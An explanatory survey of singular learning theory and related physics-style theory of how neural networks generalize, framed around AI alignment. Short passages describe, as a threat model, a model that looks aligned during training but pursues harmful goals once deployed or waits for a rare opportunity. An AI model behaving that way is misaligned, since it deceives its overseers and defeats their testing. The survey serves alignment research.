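# Physics and mathematics approaches to the theoretical foundations of AI alignment

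## What a theory of alignment would have to explain

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including in situations unlike its training. Several research programs are trying to develop theoretical foundations for alignment, using tools from statistical physics, learning theory and formal mathematics. They include singular learning theory, which studies the geometry of the solutions that training can reach; work that applies renormalization, a physicist's method for discarding small-scale detail, to neural networks; and proposals to formally prove that a system is safe before anyone uses it. All of them start from the fact that a modern AI system's behavior results from the data and training procedure its developers choose, rather than being written by hand.

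Definitions of alignment vary in emphasis. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as aligned if it is "trying to do what a human wants it to do". Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a set of research priorities discussed by scientists and officials from 13 countries, includes intended behavior, goals and values in its glossary definition, and notes that current work mostly concerns behavior. Behavior is the part that developers can test, but two systems can behave identically in every test while pursuing different goals, and the difference appears only when circumstances change.

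### Training and its many solutions

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the training data. To lower the loss, gradient descent repeatedly calculates how it would change if each parameter rose slightly (the gradient), then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces it. The new parameters are θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the old parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. In practice, developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data at each step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every parameter and every gradient, but the complexity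 of the whole system keeps them from understanding it.

A model with two parameters is enough to show the problem. Let f(x) = ax + bx², and let the training data be two examples, f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The model gets the first example right whatever a and b are, so the squared-error loss is (a + b − 1)². Suppose gradient descent starts at a = b = 0, where the loss is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the first step brings both parameters to 0.2 and the loss to 0.36, and the second brings them to 0.32 and the loss to about 0.13. The parameters converge to a = b = ½, where the loss is 0.

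But every pair with a + b = 1 has zero loss. The pair (1, 0) is a straight line and (0, 1) is a parabola. Suppose the developer wanted the straight line. At x = 2, the line gives 2, the parabola gives 4, and the solution that training found gives 3. If training had started at a = 0.6 and b = 0, it would have ended at (0.8, 0.2), which gives 2.4. The data can't distinguish between these solutions, so the form of the model, the update rule and the starting point determined which one training found.

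Machine learning researchers call this underspecification, and it persists in larger networks. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment with 278 models that differed only in their random seeds, which set their initial parameters and the order of their training data. All reached a similar loss. The experimenters then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a new task) and measured its accuracy on inputs of a kind that the fine-tuning data did not contain. Some models generalized and others never did. Accuracy on the fine-tuning distribution did not reveal which models would fail. The median there was 0.89, and the models that never generalized did as well as the ones that did. The experimenters also could not attribute success to the initial parameters. When they combined the initial parameters of ten models with one another's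 data orders, a model's original score did not predict how well its initial parameters would do with a different order.

### From parameters to functions

Alignment concerns what a network does, so theorists often study the function that the network computes rather than its parameters. The parameter-function map sends each setting of the parameters to the function that the network computes with that setting. Mingard and others take the term from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). Many settings can lead to the same function. For example, if a model with parameters a and b outputs abx on input x, then a = 1, b = 1 and a = 2, b = ½ give identical behavior on every input. Watanabe (2024) concludes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*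 that when the role of each parameter is not unique, inspecting the parameters does not reveal whether the model learned what its designer intended.

The map is also very uneven. Some functions occupy far more of the parameter space than others, so randomly chosen parameters produce them far more often. This is one source of inductive bias, the tendency of a learning system to reach some solutions more often than others that fit the data equally well.

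*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias in a case small enough to analyze. The networks took seven bits and returned one, so there were only 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs. They were trained on 64 of these and tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of those at random does no better than chance on the test half. The networks did much better than chance, as long as the target function was simple.

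The explanation is that two exponentials cancel. Let K be the complexity of a function, roughly the length of its shortest description (the experimenters estimated it with a compression algorithm). The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2ᴷ, so nearly all functions are complex. But the probability that a randomly initialized network computes a particular function falls roughly like 2⁻ᴷ, which gives simple functions a real chance. Mingard and colleagues then deliberately weakened this bias by drawing the initial parameters from a wider distribution. The networks still reached zero training error but generalized much worse on simple targets. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation would be. Strikingly, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function in the weakened networks, but even that bias was too weak for them to generalize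 well on simple targets.

A bias toward simplicity helps when the right answer is simple, but it is less clear that it helps with alignment. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that human values involve many contingent rules and edge cases, so a shortcut that agrees with the intended behavior on most training examples may well be simpler than the intended behavior. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a worse possibility, in which inductive bias leads to a model that looks aligned throughout training but pursues harmful goals once deployed. Whether simplicity favors such a model is an open question, and the Boolean experiments do not test it directly.

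### The posterior as an idealized model of training

SGD is hard to analyze, so many theorists replace it with something easier. They start from a prior, here the probability P(f) that a network with random parameters computes the function f. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a posterior, the distribution after the data S come in:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S)

If the data contain no noise, P(S | f) is 1 when f fits every training example and 0 otherwise. The posterior is then the distribution of functions left after drawing parameters at random many times and discarding every network that makes a mistake on the training data. Nobody trains a large network this way, because almost every draw would fail.

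In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested how closely real training matches Bayesian sampling. They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, counted how often each function appeared, and compared the counts with an estimate of the posterior. The two agreed well across several architectures, data sets and variants of SGD. Their answer to the title's question is "Well, almost", since batch size and optimizer made small but measurable differences. The tests used two-way classification on modest data sets, distinguished functions only by their outputs on a test set, and estimated the posterior with a theory of infinitely wide networks. The result is therefore solid for small classifiers but only suggestive for larger models. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases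 that the optimizer adds.

The correspondence between training and Bayesian inference is exact in one case, when gradient descent runs on the full data set with a constant pull of the parameters toward zero and independent Gaussian noise added at every step. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives this result, which holds in the limit of very small steps, where the process settles into a Bayesian posterior. In ordinary SGD, the noise comes from the random choice of batches, and *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) notes that it has more structure than independent Gaussian noise. Much of the theory that follows is about posteriors, so its results may not carry over to networks trained in practice.

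### The physics dictionary

The posterior over parameters has a form that physicists know as the Boltzmann distribution. A physical system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to e^(−E/T). Replacing the energy with the loss, summed over the training examples, gives the posterior, up to a factor from the prior. The following table is based on Watanabe's account of this correspondence.

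| Statistical physics | Learning |
|---|---|
| State of the system | Setting of the parameters |
| Random interactions between the parts | Training data |
| Energy | Loss, summed over the training data |
| Temperature | Amount of noise in training |
| Equilibrium distribution | Posterior |
| Partition function Z | Total weight of all parameter settings, before normalization |
| Free energy | −log Z, at temperature 1 |

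The partition function Z is the sum of all the weights e^(−E/T), and dividing each weight by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, suppose a system has two states, A with energy 0 and B with energy 1. At temperature 1 their weights are 1 and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, so Z ≈ 1.37. State A has probability 1/1.37, or 73%, and B has 27%. The system's free energy is −log 1.37 ≈ −0.31. At higher temperatures, the energy difference affects the probabilities less. At temperature 10 the split is close to even (52% to 48%), while at temperature 0.1 the system is almost always in A.

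Now suppose that B is a group of ten states, each with energy 1, while A is still a single state. In learning terms, A is an excellent solution that requires precise parameter settings, and B is a slightly worse solution that works with many settings. At temperature 1, A has weight 1 and B has weight 10 × 0.37 ≈ 3.7. B now has 79% of the probability because it contains more states, even though each of them is less probable than A. The free energy of a region at this temperature is minus the logarithm of its weight, which is 0 for A and about −1.3 for B, and the region with the lower free energy is more probable. Physicists write the same quantity as F = U − TS, energy minus temperature times entropy, where the entropy of B is log 10 ≈ 2.3.

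More data can reverse the result. The loss is a sum over examples, so tripling the number of examples of the same kind raises the energy gap from 1 to 3. The weight of B falls to 10e⁻³ ≈ 0.5, and its probability falls to 33%. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this competition to model misalignment, where B is a simple, misaligned solution and A is a complex, aligned one. With too little data, the posterior can concentrate on the misaligned solution even though the aligned one fits the data better. A real network's parameters vary continuously, so its states can't be counted and a measure of volume has to replace the number ten. Singular learning theory uses the learning coefficient as this measure.

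### Explaining, steering and guaranteeing

Researchers differ in what they want from a theory. Some want to explain what a network has learned. Simon and colleagues hope for a "mechanics" of learning, comparable to the mechanics of moving bodies, partly because governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. Others want to steer what a network will learn. To align models, developers already try to do this by adjusting the training data, for example by adding human judgments of which answers are better. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call this an indirect form of programming and want a science that would let developers predict what structure a given change in the data will produce.

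The most ambitious aim is to guarantee behavior. Singapore AISI defines verification as giving justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification, the exact statement of what it should do. Validation means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. A flawless proof can still be about the wrong specification, and no theorem about neural networks can rule that out.

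Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee achieving another. An engineer might steer a network reliably without being able to say what is inside it, and a good explanation may reveal that a network is dangerous without offering any way to fix it. Some people also doubt that explanation is worth the effort. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss two such doubts: that trial and error has brought the field this far and may go on working, and that large networks may be too complicated to understand. Against the first they cite steam engines, which inventors built by tinkering until rising pressures caused fatal accidents and made thermodynamics necessary. The parallel is fair but somewhat worrying, because on this account the accidents came before the theory.

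### Average-case claims and worst-case guarantees

An average-case claim describes typical behavior, such as how often a system errs over some distribution of inputs or what a typical training run produces. A worst-case guarantee is a bound that holds for every input or situation in a stated class. Physics mostly deals in averages, which works because a gas, for example, has so many molecules that departures from the average hardly matter. Simon and colleagues want the theory of deep learning to favor accurate predictions of averages over rigorous bounds too.

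Classical learning theory offers rigorous bounds, but for neural networks these are often too loose to use. One standard result, which Mingard and colleagues apply to their Boolean problem, says that if a learner fits its training data, its error is at most (ln N − ln δ)/m, where N is the number of functions available, m the number of training examples and δ the accepted probability that the bound fails. With all 2¹²⁸ functions available and 64 examples, this limit is at least 1.39. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound, though true, rules nothing out. Even a tight bound of this type would limit only the average error over inputs, and only for inputs that resemble the training data.

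Good average behavior is not enough to make a system safe if one action could cause a catastrophe. A system that behaves well in all but one in a million cases will misbehave about a thousand times in a billion requests, which may be tolerable for typing errors but not for catastrophic actions. UK AISI notes that some proofs about debate, a training method in which AI systems argue before a judge, show that a property such as honesty holds in all but a small fraction ε of cases and leave open what happens in the rest. An attacker who searches for bad inputs makes the problem worse, because the inputs no longer come from the distribution used to compute the average. A misaligned system that waits for a rare opportunity would have the same effect.

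## Singular learning theory and why networks generalize

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a theory of Bayesian learning that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed over more than twenty years. It covers models in which many parameter settings produce the same function, as they do in neural networks. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, describes how much of the parameter space around a solution performs almost equally well. The mathematician Daniel Murfet and others have applied the theory to deep learning and alignment. Some introductions to SLT also presented it as the explanation for why neural networks generalize, but that claim turned out to be too strong.

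### Regular and singular models

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and any small change in the parameters changes the distribution at a nonzero rate (that is, the Fisher information matrix is positive definite). Fitting a straight line to noisy points is a regular problem, because any change to the slope or the intercept changes the predictions. As data accumulate, the posterior of a regular model narrows to a bell-shaped peak around the best parameters, and much of textbook statistics depends on this. All other models are singular, in the terminology of *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026).

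Neural networks are singular. Many of them use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. This degeneracy alone would be a technicality, but Murfet told Filan in the May 2024 podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the theory is interesting because different solutions have different kinds of degeneracy. For example, if a solution ignores one unit's output, that unit's incoming weights can take any value.

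The earlier model f(x) = abx is about as small as a singular model can be. Suppose the right answer is zero for every x, and the loss is the squared error at x = 1, which is a²b². The loss is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best parameters form two crossing lines. At the crossing point, changing either parameter alone keeps the loss at zero, but changing both raises it.

### Volume and the learning coefficient

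λ describes how fast the volume of good parameters shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, trace this law to Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities. That theorem provides coordinates in which the loss near any point is a simple product of powers, however tangled the set of solutions looks.

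Suppose a and b each lie between −1 and 1, so the parameter space is a square. For the loss a² + b², the good parameters form a disc of area πε, which gives λ = 1 and m = 1. For the loss a²b², they form a cross-shaped region of area 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε). The second term dominates for small ε, so λ = ½ and m = 2. The loss a², which does not depend on b, also has λ = ½, but with m = 1.

| Loss | Share of the square with loss below 0.01 | Share with loss below 0.0001 | λ | m |
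|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.8% | 0.008% | 1 | 1 |
| a² | 10% | 1% | ½ | 1 |
| a²b² | 33% | 5.6% | ½ | 2 |

In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so 2λ is a kind of effective parameter count. Murfet's example in the interview is a model with ten parameters whose loss is a sum of only eight squares, which has λ = 4 and so an effective count of 8. The count can also be fractional. The loss a⁶ + b² has λ = 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3, and so a count of 4/3, because a⁶ rises so slowly near a = 0. Wang and Murfet also interpret λ as the number of bits needed to specify a parameter setting twice as close to the truth.

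The local learning coefficient (LLC) is defined the same way, but using only the volume near one chosen solution. Researchers can therefore use it to compare two solutions of the same network, and can estimate it in real networks by random sampling.

### How more data changes the favored solution

Suppose there are n training examples. In the posterior, a parameter setting whose average loss is K above the minimum loses weight by a factor of e^(−nK). Settings with K well below 1/n lose almost nothing, and settings with K far above 1/n hardly count. The total weight of a solution with average loss L is therefore roughly e^(−nL) times the volume V(1/n). Watanabe proved that the free energy, minus the logarithm of this weight, has the form

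F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

For a² + b², the integral of e^(−n(a² + b²)) over the plane is π/n. Minus its logarithm is log n − log π, so the coefficient of log n is 1. In a regular model, the second term becomes (d/2) log n, which is the complexity penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models.

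*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) sets out the theorem's conditions in full. The examples must be independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the parameters must lie in a bounded region where the prior is well behaved. The log-probabilities must be analytic in the parameters, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. A further condition, on variance, implies that all the best parameters make the same predictions on the data distribution.

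Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 higher than solution B, but its λ is lower by 10. Leaving out the smaller terms, A has the lower free energy as long as 0.01n is less than 10 log n. With 1,000 examples, the higher loss adds 10 to A's free energy relative to B's and the lower λ subtracts 69, so A is more probable by a factor of e⁵⁹. The two solutions are equally probable at n ≈ 9,100, and with 500 more examples B is already almost 90 times as probable as A. Because the change is so abrupt, SLT researchers call it a phase transition, like water freezing. If A is the misaligned solution and B the aligned one in Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' model of misalignment, a developer with 5,000 examples would get A.

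If A and B have equal losses, the difference in their λ terms makes A n¹⁰ times as probable as B. Among solutions that fit equally well, the posterior concentrates on those with the lowest λ, which Watanabe calls internal model selection. This is a theorem about the posterior, and Wang and Murfet treat its extension to SGD as a hypothesis.

### What the theory explains about generalization

Joar Skalse, who had worked on generalization a few years earlier, became skeptical of these claims. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, states the puzzle with a network of 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. Such a network can fit random labels, so it is flexible enough to fit the training images and get everything else wrong. In practice it does well on new images. A polynomial with 500,000 coefficients should, by default, do terribly. (A commenter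 replied that polynomial regression often improves too when one keeps adding terms, so the contrast may be less sharp than this.)

According to SLT, the average excess loss on new data in Bayesian learning is about λ/n when the model can represent the truth, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of examples. A regular model with 500,000 parameters has λ = 250,000, so with 50,000 examples the formula gives an excess loss of 5. That is worse than guessing randomly among ten digits, which gives a loss of log 10 ≈ 2.3. If the network's λ were 500, the excess loss would be only 0.01. The formula is for large n and may not apply here, but these numbers show how a model can have more parameters than examples and still generalize.

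Whether real networks have such low values of λ is a separate question, and mathematicians can derive λ exactly in only a few cases. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound. Consider a network with one input, nine hidden units and one output, where each hidden unit applies the function tanh and the true function is zero. The power series of tanh has terms in x, x³, x⁵ and so on. The bound counts how many of these terms, starting from the lowest, can be included before their exponents add up to more than the number of input weights, which is nine. Since 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, three terms count, and each adds ½ to λ. So λ is at most 3/2, while a regular model with the same 18 parameters would have λ = 9. For networks with one input, the bound matches the exact values found in earlier work. However, zero is the easiest possible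 target, and no comparable result exists for a large language model trained on text.

In the comments under Skalse's post, Murfet separated two questions. The first is how any model with so many parameters can generalize at all. He thought SLT came close to answering this, apart from some doubts about the large-n limit and the link between SGD and the posterior. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on the data people care about, and Murfet conceded that SLT was far from answering it. SLT reduces this question to why networks have a low loss and a low λ on natural data (along with a second quantity from Watanabe's theory, the singular fluctuation), and he did not know the answer. Skalse replied that he was criticizing SLT for exactly this gap.

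### Low λ without simplicity

Skalse's central argument is that SLT's theorems can't identify what is special about neural networks. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias comes from its prior and its parameter-function map, and the theorems hold for almost any choice of either. Skalse calls the generalization theorem "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand" because it guarantees good performance relative to the learner's prior, which may be a poor match for the world.

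To illustrate this, Skalse constructed a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of degree four. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two others, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a product of five. The only training example is f(1) = 1, which both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit. Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lower λ, because the parameters can move in more directions without changing the function, and concluded that the learner is biased toward complexity.

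The calculation does not support this. If there is enough data to determine all five coefficients, producing the constant 1 requires the first parameter to equal 1 and the other four products to equal 0. These five conditions leave ten free directions at a typical solution. Producing x⁴ also takes five conditions, so λ is 5/2 in both cases. Only the multiplicity differs. It is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, because a product of k factors that must equal 0 contributes k − 1 extra logarithms, while a product that must equal 1 contributes none. A higher multiplicity means more volume, so the difference slightly favors the constant. With Skalse's single training example, the parameters that produce either function lie in the same smooth set of solutions, where λ is ½ everywhere.

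The general point also holds in a smaller model, f(x) = a³ + bx⁴. If the true function is the constant 1, the best parameters are a = 1 and b = 0. The loss rises quadratically in both directions, so λ = 1. If the true function is x⁴, the best parameters are a = 0 and b = 1. Near them the loss behaves like a⁶ + (b − 1)², so λ = 2/3. By the λ/n rule, this learner needs only two thirds as much data to learn x⁴ to a given accuracy as to learn a constant, although few people would call x⁴ the simpler function.

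Murfet was not sure which solution had the lower λ in Skalse's polynomial, but he readily agreed that models of this kind exist. He answered that λ and Kolmogorov complexity measure different things. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program for a function and does not depend on the learner, whereas λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter setting within a given model. Some intuitively simple functions can therefore be hard to refine in a particular model.

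Their positions ended up close. Skalse accepted that the polynomial was "definitely pathological" and that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but maintained that this is an extra assumption that SLT does not prove. Murfet accepted that introductory posts had led readers to think SLT explained more than it did. He now saw SLT as valuable mainly for studying phase transitions and how structure forms during training, and Skalse also expected it to be useful there. Skalse was right that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalize, even though the polynomial was a bad example.

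Skalse preferred to explain generalization by the simplicity bias that Mingard and colleagues measured. Skalse argued that the mathematics of SLT is unnecessary given that bias and a rough match between SGD and random sampling. The essay *My impression of singular learning theory* (2023) similarly argues that algebraic geometry is not needed, because computers store parameters with finite precision and one can count how many settings produce each function.

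These accounts have more in common with SLT than the debate suggests, because they all depend on volume. Counting settings gives the volume at one fixed resolution, and λ gives the rate at which the volume shrinks as the resolution gets finer. That rate determines how the balance between two solutions shifts with more data, as in the example with A and B. The rate isn't needed to find out which functions are common among random networks.

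### Infinite data and sharp corners

Skalse also objects that SLT describes the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already shows that any reasonable learner generalizes well. A defender of SLT can fairly reply that the free energy formula also gives the rate of improvement. But the formula has a remainder that nobody knows how to calculate in general, and the remainder can easily outweigh log log n, which is about 2.2 at n = 9,100 and only 3.3 at n = 1 trillion. If the remainders of A and B differed by 5 in A's favor, the changeover in the worked example would move from 9,100 to about 9,700 examples.

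Murfet told Filan that in his group's experiments on one small model, the constant part of the remainder did matter at the values of n they used. The constant part includes the effect of the prior, and he speculated that it might explain the known influence of a network's initial parameters on what it learns. In a space with millions of dimensions, ε may also have to be extremely small before the volume law holds.

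Skalse's other technical objection concerns singular points, such as the crossing in a²b². SLT researchers hoped that the most singular points would dominate the posterior, in which case a short list of them might reveal everything a network could learn. Skalse pointed out that this requires both infinite data and an analytic loss, and the loss of a ReLU network is not analytic.

The two-parameter square shows how much depends on this. A small square around the crossing point, with a and b both between −0.1 and 0.1, covers 1% of the total area. With the analytic loss a²b², the small square holds 42% of the parameters with loss below 10⁻⁶ and 69% of those with loss below 10⁻¹². Its share approaches 100% as the threshold falls, but very slowly. If the loss is instead the smaller of |a| and |b|, the best parameters form the same two lines, but the loss has sharp creases. The small square then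 holds about 10% of the low-loss parameters however strict the threshold is. It also contains 10% of the length of the two lines, so the crossing point gets no special weight.

Skalse did not think the lack of an analytic loss was serious by itself, since smooth functions can approximate ReLU closely. But a close approximation can still differ in the fine detail that the infinite-data limit depends on. *My impression of singular learning theory* adds that if the fine geometry were essential, networks should generalize worse when engineers store their parameters at lower precision, and this has not been a major problem. Both arguments weaken the idea that exact singular points govern learning. They count much less against the broader claim that solutions with more volume are more probable, which depends only on volume at a realistic resolution.

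### Description length

Later work has made the relation between λ and other kinds of simplicity more precise. Urdshals and colleagues considered a sender transmitting n data points to a receiver who has the same network architecture. The sender first transmits a setting of the parameters, rounded to some precision, and then the data in a code based on that network's predictions. Coarser rounding shortens the description of the parameters but lengthens that of the data. The total message is shortest when the parameters are specified just precisely enough to bring the loss within about 1/n of its minimum. The region of parameters that meets this tolerance takes up a fraction V ≈ (1/n)^λ of parameter space, so specifying it takes a message of length log(1/V) ≈ λ log n.

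Their theorem shows that, for any true distribution the model can represent, there is a code of this kind whose length exceeds that of a code based on the true distribution by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded term. So λ is a description length after all, but one that depends on the shared architecture. This dependence also explains the model a³ + bx⁴, where the architecture itself gives x⁴ a short description.

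Urdshals and colleagues also tested the connection on Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's parameters to coarser and coarser grids until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer grids, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training, with an R² of 0.98. This is good evidence that the estimates capture something real about the models, but weaker evidence for the theorem, because 0.5 is a large increase in loss and the theorem concerns very small ones.

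Troiani and Murfet connected λ to programs in general, through a distribution that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The Solomonoff probability of a string is the chance that a universal computer, one that can run any program, produces output beginning with that string when it is fed random bits, so strings with short programs are likely. Troiani and Murfet constructed a single program that imitates a Bayesian learner. It picks a region of parameter space at random and prints a data point using the parameters at the region's center, then keeps narrowing the region and printing another point, forever. The regions shrink fast enough that the total error from using their centers is at most a factor of e^(π²/6), or about 5.2.

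It follows that minus the logarithm of the Solomonoff probability of the data is at most nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant, which includes the length of the program that describes the model. Program length therefore adds a fixed amount to the bound, while λ determines how the part due to finding good parameters grows with the amount of data. This is only an upper bound, and some other program might compress the same data far better, so neither a low λ nor a low Kolmogorov complexity implies the other.

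### Programs with the same behavior

Murfet and Troiani (2025) calculated the local geometry of programs directly in *Programs as Singularities*. They worked with Turing machines, idealized computers that follow a table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. A table of rules is discrete, so it has no nearby points and no volume. Murfet and Troiani therefore gave the machine some probability of reading the wrong entry each time it looks one up in the table. These probabilities are continuous parameters, and an ordinary program is the point where they are all zero.

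Two programs can compute the same function but respond differently to errors. They then fit any data set equally well but can have different values of λ, and with enough data the posterior concentrates around the one with the lower value. Internal model selection can therefore favor one program over another because of how it works, even when both compute the same function. This makes the result relevant to alignment, but λ measures tolerance to errors, and the theory doesn't connect that tolerance to good intentions.

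One of their examples is a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. Its table has six rules, and there are 30 ways for a single entry to be wrong. They ran the machine for two steps on the six strings of length one or two. For 24 of the 30 errors, a single misreading never changed the answer. Two combinations of the other six errors also cancel out to second order, so the loss curves upward in only four of the 30 directions. One of these is an error in the rule that keeps the machine in its "accept" state after it has found an A, where an error would obviously matter.

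Murfet and Troiani also proved that error correction limits λ. Suppose a program still gives the right answer after any C misreadings among d entries that may go wrong (strictly, d counts the possible wrong values). The chance of a wrong answer then starts at order C + 1 in the error probabilities, and the loss, which behaves like the square of that chance, starts at order 2(C + 1). A loss this flat leaves a large volume of low-loss parameters, and λ is at most d/(2(C + 1)). For the 24 harmless errors of the example machine, with the other six entries held fixed, C is 1, so λ is at most 6, compared with 12 if C were 0. Error correction usually requires extra steps or copies, so simplicity in the sense of low λ can favor programs that are longer than necessary, whereas Kolmogorov complexity favors short ones. Whether adding error correction to a particular machine lowers its λ overall depends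 on which entries can go wrong, including those that do the correcting.

The geometry also depends on the computer that runs the program. Murfet and Troiani describe a universal machine that recognizes part of a program and looks up the answer in a built-in table instead of running that part. Any structure in that part then disappears from the geometry. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the choice of machine, but switching machines changes it by at most a constant. Nobody has found a similar result for the λ of a program. The choice is less arbitrary for a neural network, because its architecture already fixes what each parameter does.

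## Measuring the complexity of trained networks

Mathematicians can rarely calculate λ exactly, so *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proposes estimating it by disturbing the trained parameters at random and measuring how much the loss rises. If a solution occupies a large volume of parameter space, most small disturbances raise the loss only a little, and the estimate is low.

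### From volume to average loss

Let w* be the trained parameters, and suppose the volume V(ε) around them is proportional to ε^λ. The density of parameters at excess loss ε is then proportional to ε^(λ−1). Now give each parameter setting the weight e^(−nβε), where n is the number of training examples and β is 1 divided by the temperature. With these weights, the average excess loss is λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ recovers λ, which leads to the estimator

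λ̂ = nβ(E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*))

Here Lₙ is the average loss on the n examples, and E is the average over parameters w drawn with these weights. For the loss a² + b², the average excess loss is 1/(nβ), so λ̂ = 1, the correct value.

Lau and colleagues draw w from a modified posterior, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where ‖w − w*‖ is the distance from the trained parameters. The γ term localizes the posterior. Without it, samples could wander off to other solutions, which have their own values of λ. The factor β tempers the posterior, and Lau and colleagues set it to 1/log n, following a theorem of Watanabe's. The average of nLₙ(w) is roughly nLₙ(w*) + λ/β, so this choice makes it match the leading terms of the free energy, nLₙ(w*) + λ log n.

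With a million examples, log n is about 13.8 and nβ is about 72,400. If the sampled parameters have an average loss 0.01 higher than the trained network's, λ̂ is 724, which corresponds to an effective parameter count of about 1,450.

The formula has a small bias even if the sampling is perfect. For the loss a²b² on the square used earlier, with a million examples, it gives λ as about 0.42 instead of ½, because the derivation leaves out the logarithm in the volume law. An error of 0.08 hardly matters when λ is in the hundreds.

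### Langevin sampling

Nobody can average over all the parameter settings of a large network, so Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent that produces approximate samples from a posterior. It works as follows:

1. Start at the trained parameters w*.
2. Pick a random batch of training examples and calculate the gradient of the loss on that batch, ∇L_B(w).
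3. Change the parameters by (η/2)[−nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w* − w)] plus Gaussian noise of variance η, where η is the step size. The gradient term lowers the loss, the γ term pulls the parameters back toward w*, and the noise pushes them in a random direction.
4. Record the loss on the batch and return to step 2, usually for thousands of steps.
5. Discard the early steps, before the loss has leveled off. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

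Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each run in their main tests.

### Tests against known values

The best available test uses deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by several matrices in a row. A single matrix could replace them, so these networks are useless in practice, but many different sets of matrices have the same product. The model abx is the smallest example. In 2024 the mathematician Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of deep linear networks of any depth.

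Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500 such networks, with between about 1,000 and 100 million parameters. Their estimates were close to Aoyagi's values across this range, including at solutions SGD found. This accuracy is impressive given how many approximations the method involves.

The comparison was flawed, however, because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among all perfect solutions, whereas Lau and colleagues measured the LLC at a randomly chosen one, where it could be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, fixed this by constructing solutions whose individual LLCs they could calculate. They found that plain SGLD could give accurate estimates on average, but only at step sizes where many runs broke down numerically. A variant called RMSProp-SGLD, which adapts the step size to each parameter, was accurate over a wider range. RMSProp-SGLD still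 overestimated the LLC at typical solutions, while plain SGLD underestimated it at the most degenerate ones.

Deep linear networks are also an easy case in one respect, because their LLC is always half the number of independent conditions a solution must meet. They therefore don't test whether the estimator can handle a loss like a⁴, which rises more slowly than a quadratic near its minimum and has λ = ¼. Ordinary networks may well have directions in which the loss behaves this way.

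Lau and colleagues also tried the estimator on ResNet18, an image classifier whose true λ is unknown. Training with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum lowered the LLC estimates and raised accuracy on new images, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. This fits the prediction that a lower λ goes with better generalization, but it is only a correlation.

### Stages in a small language model

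Estimating the LLC repeatedly during training shows how a model's complexity changes as it learns. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this for a transformer language model with about 3 million parameters. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and use components called attention heads to move information from earlier tokens to later ones. This model had two layers of attention heads and none of the other processing layers that transformers normally have.

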